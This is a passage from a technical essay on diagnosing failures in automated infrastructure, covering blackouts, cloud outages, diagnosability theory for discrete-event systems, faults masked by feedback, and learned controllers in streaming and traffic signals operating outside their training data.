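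Bialek says that inverters may malfunction where the grid is weak and that their control loops can accidentally interact in harmful ways. According to Bialek, the resulting oscillations have been seen in many countries and are not well understood. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe a case from 6 April 2026, when a utility in the eastern United States took a 500 kV line out of service to work on a switch. This left an area with several solar plants only weakly connected, and reactive power began to oscillate at 0.22 Hz over a wide region. The oscillation stopped when the line returned to service. Initial analysis suggests that the solar plants' controllers had become unstable in combination with the surrounding grid. An operator could stop such an oscillation by undoing the last switching action, without knowing which controller was at fault.

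None of this shows that secrecy causes the delays in diagnosis. Sparse measurements might explain them just as well, and even the manufacturer's engineers might struggle to predict how their product behaves alongside other products.

### An alarm system that failed silently

Before the blackout of 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio had good measurements and plenty of time but still misjudged the state of the grid. The blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and began in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the software that raised and logged alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event. It produced no more alarms and gave no sign that it had stopped, so to the operators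 the failure looked the same as a grid without problems. The Task Force notes that such a system can warn operators of its own failure, but FirstEnergy's did not have that function.

The failure then spread through the control room's computers. Unprocessed data piled up, and at 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm software failed. Its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Pens on paper charts kept drawing the last valid value as a flat line.

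Each server failure automatically paged the IT staff, who did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main server, and the diagnostics showed every process running. The alarms had not come back, but the IT staff did not ask the control room about them.

Between 15:05 and 15:57, three of FirstEnergy's 345 kV lines failed after sagging into trees. Neighbouring organisations phoned about trouble on its lines, but the operators discounted the calls because their own outdated information showed nothing wrong. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report by NERC, the North American reliability council, more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm system. Once they knew of the problem, they discussed a full restart with the IT staff but decided against it, because the grid was by then precarious and a restart would have left them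 with even less information for an unknown time.

Most of the facts the operators needed were available, because the rest of the system was still collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring control rooms. Only the state of the alarm program was hidden, and one indicator could have shown it. As with the valve light at Three Mile Island, the operators relied on a signal that indicated less than they thought.

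### Two internet outages

In some communication network failures, the automation is almost entirely software and the people diagnosing it include those who wrote it. Cloudflare's network, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, began returning error pages on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

One module in its traffic software uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file that lists the features it should consider, normally about 60, and a database query rebuilds the file every five minutes. At 11:05 engineers changed the permissions on that database. The query did not specify which set of tables to search, so it began returning duplicates from a second set. The software had reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the newer version crashed when a file exceeded that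 number.

Cloudflare's engineers first thought they were under attack. The permission change was reaching the database cluster gradually, so sometimes a good feature file went out and sometimes a bad one. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which Cloudflare describes as very unusual for an internal error. By coincidence, the company's status page also went down, although it runs on entirely separate infrastructure. An attack would have explained both failures. Customers saw the first errors at 11:28, but the engineers were not confident that the feature file was the trigger until 13:37. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

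Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but the software wrongly gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had rules to block bots would therefore have turned away many real visitors.

The outage involved a learned model, but the fault was in code that people had written, namely the query that produced the duplicates and the limit that rejected them. Nobody had to interpret the model's weights. A learned controller in a power grid would also depend on ordinary code for its inputs, and an operator who saw it misbehave would have to decide whether to suspect the learned policy or that code.

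A month before, an outage at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) had come from two copies of one program that each followed its rules. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how. Computers find AWS's DynamoDB database through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a new list of addresses. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, write the lists into the directory. Late on 19 October one Enactor was running unusually slowly, and this happened:

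1. The slow Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and began to apply it.
2. The Planner issued many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied the newest one throughout the directory.
3. The slow Enactor, still relying on its original check, wrote its old plan over the new one at DynamoDB's main address.
4. The faster Enactor ran its routine clean-up and deleted very old plans, including the one that had just come into force.

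The directory entry was now empty, so programs that looked up DynamoDB there could not connect. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could repair the entry, and engineers had to fix it by hand.

Both Enactors followed their rules, and it is sensible to check a plan before applying it and to delete old plans. AWS nevertheless calls the combination a latent defect, and repeating the check at the moment of writing would presumably have prevented this collision. The failure came from their interaction, since neither Enactor would have emptied the entry alone.

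AWS's engineers identified the directory as the source within 50 minutes and had repaired it by 2:25 am, but the disruption lasted until 2:20 pm. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and it tried to reconnect to so many at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no recovery procedure for that state. Later, health checks started removing healthy machines from service because the machines' network settings had not yet arrived. The fast diagnosis of the original fault did little to shorten these later stages.

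### Finding the cause afterwards

These failures do not support the idea that operators can normally follow automation as long as someone has written down its rules.

| Failure | What stood in the way of diagnosis | Time to a correct diagnosis | What investigators found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iberia, 2025 | Unknown relay settings and missing measurements, then sheer speed | None before the collapse | The mechanism, within 11 months; the cause of some trips remains unknown |
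| Ohio, 2003 | The hidden state of the alarm program | More than 90 minutes to suspect it | The programming error, after about eight weeks |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Intermittent symptoms and a misleading coincidence | About two hours | The faulty query and the limit it exceeded, the same day |
| AWS, 2025 | The timing of two programs' actions | 50 minutes to locate the empty entry | The full sequence of steps |

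Someone who prefers rule-based automation could still argue that written rules let investigators find the cause of a failure later, and the internet outages support this. Cloudflare identified the query that lacked a condition, AWS identified the check that had gone out of date, and both companies could then say what they would change.

The Ohio case also supports the reply, but finding the fault was much harder than looking up a rule. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how half a dozen people at GE Energy, the software's maker, worked through about a million lines of code with the utility and outside consultants. To reproduce the failure in a laboratory, they had to slow the program down while feeding it alarms. Two processes had written to the same data at the same time, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The error could occur only within a window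 of milliseconds, and the software had run for more than three million hours without the error occurring.

Because the software was written code, GE's engineers could later find the coding error, correct it and send the correction to more than 100 utilities. Engineers can also rerun a learned controller from its recorded inputs, but a bad output may not come from any one mistake they can correct.

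The Iberian case is less favourable to the reply. The panel reconstructed the overall mechanism, and its simulations showed that larger reactive reserves could have prevented the cascade. But it could not determine why some generators disconnected. Several owners told it that they had no fault records for trips before the collapse. Two inverter manufacturers volunteered data showing that rooftop solar systems tripped as the transmission voltage rose, but they provided only aggregate data. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel obtained data from Portugal and France in good time, but had significant difficulty getting it from several Spanish distribution and generating companies. Every relay had a written setting, but the settings were little help where nobody had recorded which relay acted and what it had measured.

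The closest case to a counterexample is in northern Scotland, where voltages oscillated at 8 Hz in 2021 and again in 2023. The area has a lot of wind power and few conventional plants. *Reassessing Clean Power 2030 Pathway Using Real Time Records* (2026) still describes the oscillations as unexplained, but it relies on a 2024 publication by Bialek, so someone may have found the cause since. Even so, apparently nobody had explained them by 2024, despite years of access to the records and even though engineers had designed all the equipment involved.

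Written rules also let engineers who know the relay settings calculate, before any accident, which plants would trip after a given disturbance. Albustami and Taha built a tool for this and tested it on four benchmark grids and a 2,000-node model that reproduces the Iberian mechanism. It flagged every event that went on to cause a second trip within the time the relays need to act, and never declared a plant safe that then tripped in that time. These are simulations, and the tool needs each relay's threshold and delay, or at least limits on them. Where the data are too poor, it marks the plant as not cleared. Access to the controller matters more for this purpose than whether a person wrote it, because engineers could also model a neural policy if its owner supplied it, but cannot use a written setting that a plant owner never reports.

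Finding the cause of a failure prevents the next one only if the people who run similar systems act on it. GE sent its correction to all its customers, but grid operators have no equivalent way to distribute a fix for reactive power. According to Power Magazine, the Iberian panel noted that the root causes were remarkably similar to those of a 2024 grid incident in south-eastern Europe. The panel amended two recommendations from that investigation to cover fast rises in voltage. It also recommended that operators automate their shunt reactors, so that voltage control no longer has to wait for a human decision.

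## Diagnosability: when a fault can be identified from what is observed

An operator may understand the automation perfectly and still lack the measurement that would show which part has failed. Since the 1990s, control engineers have been able to check for this problem before a plant runs. They model the plant, mark which events an operator can see, and work out whether a given fault is diagnosable, meaning that the visible events will always reveal it within a limited delay.

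*On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the theory to 1992 and 1993, when Ford was interested in on-board diagnosis of engine components and Johnson Controls in diagnosing faults in heating and ventilation equipment that technicians could not easily reach. Both had few sensors to work with, so engineers had to infer the fault from a model. Kasim Sinnamohideen of Johnson Controls argued that a simple model that switches between a few conditions was right for abrupt faults, such as a stuck valve or a failed pump. Slow faults, such as a drifting sensor, would need other methods.

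Engineers call such a model a discrete-event system. It has states, such as "valve open", and events that move it from one state to another. Some events are observable, such as a command that appears in a log. Others, usually including the faults, are unobservable.

Meera Sampath and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the standard definition in 1995. For a single fault f, it requires a number n such that

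for every run s that ends in f, and every continuation t of at least n events: if P(ω) = P(st), then ω contains f

Here P deletes the unobservable events from a run, and ω is any run that the model allows. The condition means that once n events have followed the fault, no fault-free run fits what the operator has seen. This must hold for every run with the fault and every way the system might continue afterwards. The definition only requires n to be finite, but an operator with two minutes needs it to be small.

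### A valve that sticks shut

Suppose a valve feeds hot water to a heating coil. A controller commands the valve to open and close in turn, and the operator sees these commands. The valve may stick while it is closed, with no immediate sign.

| State | Condition of the valve | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Healthy and shut | "Open" leads to 1; the fault leads to 2 |
| 1 | Healthy and open | "Close" leads to 0 |
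| 2 | Stuck, with orders to be shut | "Open" leads to 3 |
| 3 | Stuck, with orders to be open | "Close" leads to 2 |

A healthy valve alternates between states 0 and 1, and a stuck valve alternates between states 2 and 3. The log shows the same sequence in both cases (open, close, open, close), so the fault cannot be identified from it for any value of n.

If a flow sensor is added that reports "flow" or "no flow" after each order to open, the healthy loop becomes open, flow, close, and the faulty one becomes open, no flow, close. The first event after the fault is "open", which a healthy valve would also have produced, but the second is "no flow", which a healthy valve never produces. The fault is therefore diagnosable with n = 2.

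Two events can still take a long time to occur. If the valve sticks in May and the building needs no heat until October, the operator won't learn that it is stuck until October.

### Testing a model for diagnosability

The Michigan group tested for diagnosability by building a diagnoser, a second automaton that tracks every state the plant could be in and labels each one N for no fault or F for fault. Without the flow sensor, the possible states before the first order are {0N, 2F}. After "open" they are {1N, 3F}, and after "close" they are {0N, 2F} again. The diagnoser can alternate between these two sets forever without determining whether the fault has occurred, which Lafortune and colleagues call an indeterminate cycle. With the sensor, a reading of "flow" leaves only a healthy state, and "no flow" leaves only a faulty one.

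Engineers can run a diagnoser alongside the plant as monitoring software. But each of the diagnoser's states is a set of possibilities, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of plant states. The valve with the sensor has six states, so there are 12 combinations of state and label and 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets, of which only six ever arise. A plant with 50 states has up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, about 10³⁰, and engineers can't assume that most of them will never arise.

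In the early 2000s, two groups independently found a test for diagnosability that does not need the diagnoser. It runs two copies of the model side by side, a construction often called a twin plant. The first copy may fail while the second stays healthy, and both must produce the same observable events. According to *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021), the fault is undiagnosable exactly when the pair can reach a loop in which the first copy has failed and keeps taking transitions.

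Without the flow sensor, the faulty copy can go from 2 to 3 and back while the healthy one goes from 0 to 1 and back, which forms such a loop. With the sensor, both copies can produce "open", but then one can only produce "no flow" and the other only "flow", so the pair cannot continue. The copies share only one event after the fault, which confirms that the second event reveals it. A plant with 50 states has at most 100 × 50 = 5,000 pairs, which a computer can examine immediately. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) uses a modified form of the same construction.

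*A remark on diagnosability verification* (Zhang, 2026) shows that a version of the test published in 2011 can give the wrong answer if the system can stop altogether or run forever without producing a visible event. In Zhang's example, the test wrongly finds that a diagnosable fault is not diagnosable. Real software can behave this way, as the alarm program in Ohio did in 2003 when it went into an endless loop and produced nothing.

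### Time, continuous signals and separate control rooms

Timing can reveal a fault that the order of events does not. Suppose the controller for the valve without the flow sensor closes it once the room is warm, which takes at most ten minutes if hot water is flowing. If the room stays cold, the controller closes the valve anyway after thirty minutes. The log shows "open" and "close" alternating in both cases, but an operator who knows how much time passed between them can tell the cases apart.

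Timed automata add clocks to the model for this purpose, but analysing them requires much more computation. Cassez (2010), in *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems*, cites a proof that checking diagnosability is then PSPACE-complete, and few experts expect a polynomial-time method for such problems. The standard approach divides the possible clock readings into as many as |L| × |X|! × 2^|X| × K^|X| regions, where |L| is the number of discrete states, |X| the number of clocks and K the largest time that appears in the model. A model with ten states, three clocks and a K of 60 can have up to about 100 million regions.

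A power grid is a hybrid system, in which voltages vary continuously while relays and switches change state abruptly. Engineers can handle this by turning the continuous signals into events. Sampath did so for the paper feeders in Xerox printers, treating the results of a continuous analysis as a "virtual" sensor with a few possible readings. Whether a fault can be identified then depends on where the engineer sets the boundaries between readings.

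Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, keep the continuous signals and measure how far apart the possible faults are. For a single measurement, their definition amounts to

λ = the smallest value, over all wrong hypotheses m, of the average of (ŷ* − ŷₘ)² / Sₘ

where ŷ* is the measurement predicted under the true fault, ŷₘ the one predicted under the wrong hypothesis, and Sₘ the variance of the prediction error. A large λ means that the faults stand out clearly from the noise. If λ is zero, some wrong hypothesis predicts exactly the same measurements as the true one, and collecting more data under the same commands will not help.

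In large infrastructure, different people also see different events. Imagine a valve that sends hot water to either the north or the south wing of a building. Operators in the boiler room log the orders, and staff in an office across the yard log which wing warms up. Then a technician swaps two wires, and every order sends the water to the wrong wing. Each log still looks normal on its own, but anyone who compared the two would find the fault at the first order after the swap.

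This fault is diagnosable but not codiagnosable. Codiagnosability requires that, for each fault, at least one local diagnoser can detect it without information from the others. Grids have the same structure, because transmission operators, distribution companies and plant owners each hold their own records. According to the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), being able to infer that a fault has happened and being able to infer that it has not are equivalent for a single observer, but neither implies the other when several observers work separately.

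Codiagnosability can be checked in polynomial time if the number of observers is fixed, but not, as far as is known, if it can vary. This is why the same lecture notes credit earlier work with polynomial-time procedures, while Cassez proves the problem PSPACE-complete and Zhang corrects the 2011 paper for claiming a polynomial algorithm. The test needs one faulty copy of the model and one healthy copy per observer. A model with 50 states therefore gives at most 250,000 combinations with two observers, but up to nearly 10¹⁹ with ten.

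In this literature, "opacity" is a security property, unrelated to whether anyone can follow a neural network's reasoning. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) defines it as the requirement that an intruder can never be certain whether a system is, was or will be in a secret state. Security engineers want this property. The valve without the flow sensor is opaque in this sense if the secret is that it has stuck.

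### When a learned controller closes the loop

Whether a fault can be diagnosed depends on the controller. The Michigan group's heating model included the controller along with the valve, pump and boiler. Suppose the valve has its flow sensor, but a new controller learns to keep the room warm with an electric heater and stops opening the valve. A stuck valve will then never be found, even though the sensors and the possible faults are the same as before.

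Kong and colleagues give a mathematical version of this for a system with two actuators, where the task is to determine whether the second has lost half its strength. If the controller never uses the second actuator, λ stays at zero. Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, had already warned that engineers tend to design the controller and the diagnostic system separately, and that this can significantly affect diagnosability. An engineer can often tell from a written controller's rule whether it will ever open the valve, but with a neural policy this has to be computed.

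A formal check needs a finite model of the plant and the policy together. The usual method divides the range of each variable into intervals and treats each combination of intervals as one state. Ten intervals for each of 12 variables make 10¹² states. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) proves that however the state space is partitioned, the mean squared error of a model with N states falls no faster than N^(−2/m), where m is the number of dimensions. Halving the root-mean-square error therefore multiplies the lower bound on N by 2^m, or 4,096 for 12 dimensions. The result covers deterministic systems without outside inputs, so it applies to a plant under a fixed policy only while nothing disturbs it.

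Diagnosis may not need that much accuracy, however. The heating model needed only "open" and "shut" and ignored the water temperature. If a coarse model allows everything the real system can do and some things it cannot, the extra behaviour can only make faults look more ambiguous than they are. A fault that is diagnosable in the coarse model is then diagnosable in the real system, provided the model preserves the operator's observations. An engineer could start with a coarse model and refine it only where the twin plant contains a loop. It seems to be an open question whether this would produce a model of manageable size for a learned grid controller.

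*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a method that avoids the cells. Engineers train a second network as a certificate, a function whose properties are enough to prove that the system meets a requirement.

An annual friendly competition gives a good idea of what verification tools can do with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmark problems, such as a car keeping its distance and a spacecraft docking. The plants have at most 12 state variables, the networks have at most a few hundred units per layer, and the simulated time runs from 0.4 to 40 seconds. One tool, CORA, proved the required property in 14 of its 23 test cases, found a violation in seven and was inconclusive in two. For the spacecraft, CORA's estimate of the states the system could reach grew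 too large to be useful.

These problems test whether a system avoids a dangerous region or reaches a goal, not whether its faults can be diagnosed. A twin-plant test would have to follow two copies of the plant at once, so a 12-variable aircraft model would become a 24-variable problem. The way a controller is trained can greatly reduce verification time, though. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot's navigation with an ordinary controller, but about two seconds with one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Designers might also be able to train controllers for diagnosability.

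Any such proof holds for one set of weights. Retraining changes the weights, so the engineer has to run the analysis again. Retuning a written controller also invalidates an earlier analysis, but the engineer knows which number changed and can often work out the effect.

Some designs change the controller while it is in service. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) adds a correcting controller around a frozen policy for simulated walking robots. The corrector stays inactive until performance degrades for some time, and then compensates. If the fault persists, engineers can move the correction into a permanent adapter on the policy, which frees the corrector for the next fault. An operator watching the corrector's output would then presumably lose the sign that something was broken.

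### Faults that feedback hides

Even a controller that never changes can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, suppose an actuator takes a command u between 0 and 100 and delivers an output y = g × u, where g = 1 when the actuator is healthy. To reach a target output of 60, the controller sends a command of 60. If a fault reduces g to 0.8 and the controller raises its command to 75, the output is 0.8 × 75 = 60, and anyone watching only the output sees nothing wrong.

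The loss appears when demand rises. A target of 90 would now need a command of 112.5, but the controller can send at most 100, so the output stops at 80. The fault may be weeks old by then, but because the shortfall coincides with the rise in demand, an operator would naturally look for the cause there.

No learning is needed for this. The ordinary integral controller, which engineers have used for generations, follows the rule

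u(t+1) = u(t) + K × (s − y(t))

where s is the target and K a fixed gain. The command stops changing only when y equals s, whatever g may be. After the fault, each step multiplies the error by 1 − gK. With K = 0.5 and g = 0.8 that factor is 0.6.

| Steps after the fault | Command | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 48.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 66.0 | 52.8 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 69.6 | 55.7 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 73.8 | 59.1 | 0.9 |
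| 10 | 74.9 | 59.9 | 0.1 |

Sconyers, Lee and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops* (2013), using a simulated hovercraft that had to pass through five points. They cut the thrust of its left motor by 20 percent. When they replayed the commands from a healthy run, the craft missed its points, and the fault was obvious after the second point. When they switched on the feedback controller, it kept the craft on course, which hid the fault.

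The fault is still visible in the command. Dividing output by command gives 60/75 = 0.8, the actuator's remaining strength. Wu, Jiang and colleagues, in *ToMFIR-based Detection and Estimation for Incipient Actuator Faults*, build their fault indicator from both the controller's signal and the output, because indicators based on output alone miss faults that are just beginning. The calculation requires a model of the actuator and a log of the commands, but no understanding of how the controller computed them. So a neural policy masks a fault in a single actuator no more thoroughly than an integral controller does.

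A fault is harder to identify when many actuators share the work, because a controller can spread the compensation among them. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026), in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, trained a policy for a simulated floating robot with eight thrusters and a reaction wheel. During training, a second network that scored the policy's progress had access to the true faults, but the policy never did. With one faulty thruster, the robot reached its goal every time, at every severity they tried. It settled about 0.6 millimetres from the goal whether the thruster was healthy or dead, so a log of final positions would not have shown the fault.

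With four faulty thrusters, the policy succeeded in 70.2 percent of trials, compared with 4.8 percent for a policy trained without faults and 82.4 percent for one given the true faults. A version without memory reached 66.4 percent. A network without memory cannot accumulate evidence about which thruster has failed, so most of the compensation must be built into the fixed weights, and there is no running estimate of the fault that an operator could read.

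Castan and Olivarez-Mendez also tried a version that estimates the faults in readable form and uses the estimate to choose its actions, but its success rate with four faults was 11 percentage points lower. An estimator that ran alongside the policy without feeding into it should avoid that drop. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), one network rates the health of each joint from 0 to 1, using recent observations and actions, and the policy acts on those ratings. An operator could put the ratings on a screen. Learned controllers can therefore make faults visible, but training that rewards only good performance does not encourage this.

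A controller can help expose faults by issuing commands chosen for their diagnostic value. Kong and colleagues compare this to tapping the brakes lightly to find out whether they work. In their simulations of a water tank and a Mars satellite, such commands reduced both misidentifications and delays. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (Zaccaria, Sartor and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to choose the commands, and the method worked fairly well on fault behaviour that was not in the training data. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) describes a more cautious approach, which forbids actions that could take the system into states where faults cannot be told apart. Grid operators might well accept such restrictions more readily than deliberate disturbances, especially when margins are thin.

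### Testing by simulation

Learned controllers are arguably easier to analyse than much of what they replace. Engineers can copy a network with fixed weights and query the copy as often as they like. They can simulate a day twice with the same weather and demand, once with a fault and once without, and compare what the operator would have seen. If the two records match to within the noise, the fault is undiagnosable in that case. Nobody can run this comparison for a dispatcher's habits, and a grid company can run it for a vendor's inverter only if the vendor supplies a faithful model.

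Simulation can show that ambiguous cases are rare, but it does not prove that there are none. If 3,000 independent random scenarios contain no ambiguous cases, an engineer can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one scenario in 1,000 is ambiguous. This does not meet the 1995 definition, which covers every run, but it may be all that an operator needs. The main weakness is that the figure applies only to scenarios like those the simulator generates.

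An exact analysis of a whole grid is infeasible whether its controllers are learned or follow written rules. Twenty devices with two states each have over a million joint states, and a grid has thousands of devices, some with settings that the grid company does not know. Written rules do make it easier to analyse one part at a time, because an engineer can see which measurements a relay uses and leave out the rest. This is harder with a neural policy, which may respond to all of its inputs at once.

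### Faults that nobody listed

Every result in this theory concerns faults already included in the model. In the Iberian blackout, some plants disconnected at voltages the rules required them to withstand, and a model built from those rules would have had no event for such disconnections.

A diagnostic program that chooses from a list of faults can be confidently wrong when the true fault is not on the list. Kong and colleagues start with a standard method that assigns each listed fault a probability and updates the probabilities as measurements arrive. The probabilities must add up to one, so if the true fault is missing, the method may settle on whichever listed fault resembles it most. They add a statistical test that rejects any listed fault whose predicted measurements fit the actual ones badly. If the test rejects every listed fault, the true one is probably not on the list. The test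 can detect an unlisted fault only if that fault produces measurements that no listed fault would produce. At the usual settings, the test also sometimes rejects the true fault even when that fault is listed.

Interactions between components are harder to list than broken components. In the AWS outage, both programs followed their rules, so there was no component fault for a diagnoser to detect. Two learned controllers could also destabilise each other while each worked as trained. Perrow's normal accidents are by definition interactions that nobody anticipated, so a proof that every listed fault is diagnosable gives little assurance that they can be diagnosed.

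Engineers can partly get around this by listing bad conditions instead of causes. In work at Ford that preceded the 1995 definition, Feng Lin divided a system's states into groups, some normal and some faulty. The goal of diagnosis was to find out which group the system was in. One group could contain every state in which the directory entry is empty, whatever the cause. An operator would then learn quickly what had gone wrong, but would still have to work out why, and whether undoing the last action would make it better or worse.

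## Silent failure outside the training data

A learned controller can encounter an operating state unlike any in its training data. Engineers call a state out of distribution when it has little or no probability under the distribution of observations used in training. A state can be out of distribution even if no single reading is extreme. For example, a power grid controller may have trained on every line outage and every level of demand, but never on the loss of one particular line at peak demand.

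### Why the output looks normal

A neural network is a formula that accepts any numbers in the right format. A policy that picks from a fixed list of actions usually scores each action and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so some action always has the highest probability.

Suppose a policy can either hold or switch a line, and the score for switching exceeds the score for holding by 4x, where x is a rescaled line loading that stayed between −1 and 1 in training. The probability of switching is then 1/(1 + e^(−4x)). At x = 1, the edge of the training data, this is 98.2 percent. At x = 5, where there were no training data, it is 99.9999998 percent. Many common networks behave like this because they are made of straight-line pieces, and beyond the last bend the scores continue in a straight line. An operator therefore cannot conclude from a high probability that the state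 is familiar.

Conventional software sometimes stops when its rules do not fit the situation. The crash of Cloudflare's newer traffic software made it clear that something had broken. An optimiser can give more information when it fails. If demand is 100 MW and the available generators can supply only 80 MW, the solver reports that no schedule satisfies the constraints.

A written rule can also keep running silently where it should not, as Cloudflare's older software and the Spanish solar plants with a fixed power factor did. An engineer who knows where a rule stops being valid can at least write that limit into the program. A neural policy has no such limit unless someone adds one, and the training data give only a rough indication of where it should be.

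### The Puffer experiment

Video streaming provided an early large-scale field test. A streaming service cuts video into chunks a few seconds long and sends each at one of several compression levels. If the controller chooses too high a quality, the viewer's downloaded video runs out and the picture freezes. A controller called Pensieve had been trained to make this choice by reinforcement learning in a simulator that replayed recorded network speeds, and its creators reported gains of 12 to 25 percent over earlier methods.

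*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) tested Pensieve on Puffer, a Stanford website that streams live television to the public. The site randomly assigned each session to one of five controllers without telling the viewer which. The main comparison ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams.

| Controller | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
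| Fugu | Learned forecast, written planning method | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC-HM | Simple forecast, written planning method | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| BBA | Written rule based on how much video is in store | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | Learned policy | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | As MPC-HM, but more cautious | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

Pensieve's picture was worse than that of BBA, the simplest rule, and it stalled only slightly less, a difference within the statistical error. Part of this was unrelated to unfamiliar states, because Pensieve maximised bitrate rather than picture quality and received less information about each chunk than the other controllers did. But the network speeds in its training data also differed markedly from those on Puffer. When Yan and colleagues retrained it on speeds recorded at Puffer, it improved but was still significantly worse than BBA.

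They also trained a version of Fugu, their own controller, in an emulator, which runs the real streaming software over an artificial network. On the real internet, this version did worse than every other controller. The ordinary Fugu learned its forecasts from real Puffer sessions and performed best overall. Retraining it daily brought no measurable benefit over versions up to 11 months old, so conditions can stay similar to the training data for months.

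Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming* that the training data were badly balanced. Slow connections cause most stalls but were rare in the records, so a controller trained on few examples of them. The researchers sorted the recorded connections into clusters and gave priority to those from which the controller could learn most. Their controller, Gelato, ran on Puffer for more than a year, where it cut stalls by 75 percent and improved picture quality compared with the previous best learned controller. Gelato had also been trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, so that method was not what had limited Pensieve's performance.

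The advantage did not carry over to other locations. Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Wild*, ran two controllers from the same line of work, Maguro and Unagi, from servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai for 11,156 paid viewers. Both had beaten Fugu on Puffer, but in the new locations their stall rates were almost four times Fugu's. BBA, which had come last on Puffer, stalled less than either.

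These results are preliminary, based on 510 hours of streaming, only 20 of them from Mumbai. Hoffman and colleagues also suspect that Puffer had become an easier test. Fugu's stall rate there fell by roughly half between 2019 and 2025 without retraining, perhaps because viewers with bad connections stopped coming back.

### Traffic signals with missing sensors and new demand

Traffic researchers have tested unfamiliar conditions more systematically, though mostly in simulation. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained signal controllers in one traffic simulator and ran them in a second that stood in for the real world. In one set of tests, each lane's vehicle detector had a given probability of being broken for the whole run. The comparison included a fixed timetable, which needs no detectors, and MaxPressure, a written rule that gives green to the movement with the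 largest difference between the queues before and after the junction.

The table gives average travel times in seconds for a standard learned controller and the two written ones.

| Site | Learned, no fault | Learned, 20% failure | Learned, 50% failure | MaxPressure, 50% failure | Fixed timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, 1 junction | 118 | 168 | 2,499 | 972 | 183 |
| Tempe, 1 junction | 143 | 154 | 155 | 401 | 198 |
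| Tempe, 16 junctions | 76 | 90 | 324 | 226 | 133 |
| Cologne, 3 junctions | 68 | 82 | 82 | 1,384 | 169 |

At the Bullhead City junction, the learned controller did better than the timetable when a few detectors were broken, but far worse when more were. The number of vehicles that got through fell from 1,348 to 53 per run. The controller kept choosing signal phases, and nothing in its output indicated the change. An operator who knew the detectors were broken could have switched to the timetable.

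MaxPressure also failed, and in Cologne it did far worse than the learned controller. Each figure comes from a single run. At Bullhead City, the results are identical for 5 and 20 percent detector failure, and for 50 and 70 percent, so which detectors fail probably matters more than how many.

The same collapse occurred even when every detector worked but detected vehicles only in the last 100 metres before the stop line. The average travel time at Bullhead City rose to 2,333 seconds. Training on randomly corrupted readings reduced it to 139 seconds, but at the single Tempe junction, the same training raised travel time from 155 to 485 seconds when half the detectors failed. Al Rafi and colleagues found no remedy for bad sensor data that worked on every network.

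*MDRC* (2026) describes another approach, in which a program reconstructs corrupted readings before the controller uses them. Its tests include an hour of real roadside measurements with half the detector channels disabled. An operator would still need to know which readings are reconstructed.

Traffic demand can also differ from the patterns a controller was trained on. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) simulated one hypothetical junction and compared learned controllers with actuated control, a common rule-based method that extends or ends a green light as vehicles arrive. They optimised the actuated timings separately for each test pattern. On a demand pattern used in training, average delay was 11 to 32 percent lower with the learned controllers than with actuated control, depending on the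 traffic movement.

The next test used a very different traffic pattern. A controller trained on only one pattern now caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic, while one trained on three patterns still did better on most movements. On an index where zero means identical, the new pattern was 0.603 away from the single training pattern but only 0.349 from the nearest of the three. Wider training may therefore have helped partly by making the test pattern less unfamiliar.

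### Power grids with changed layouts

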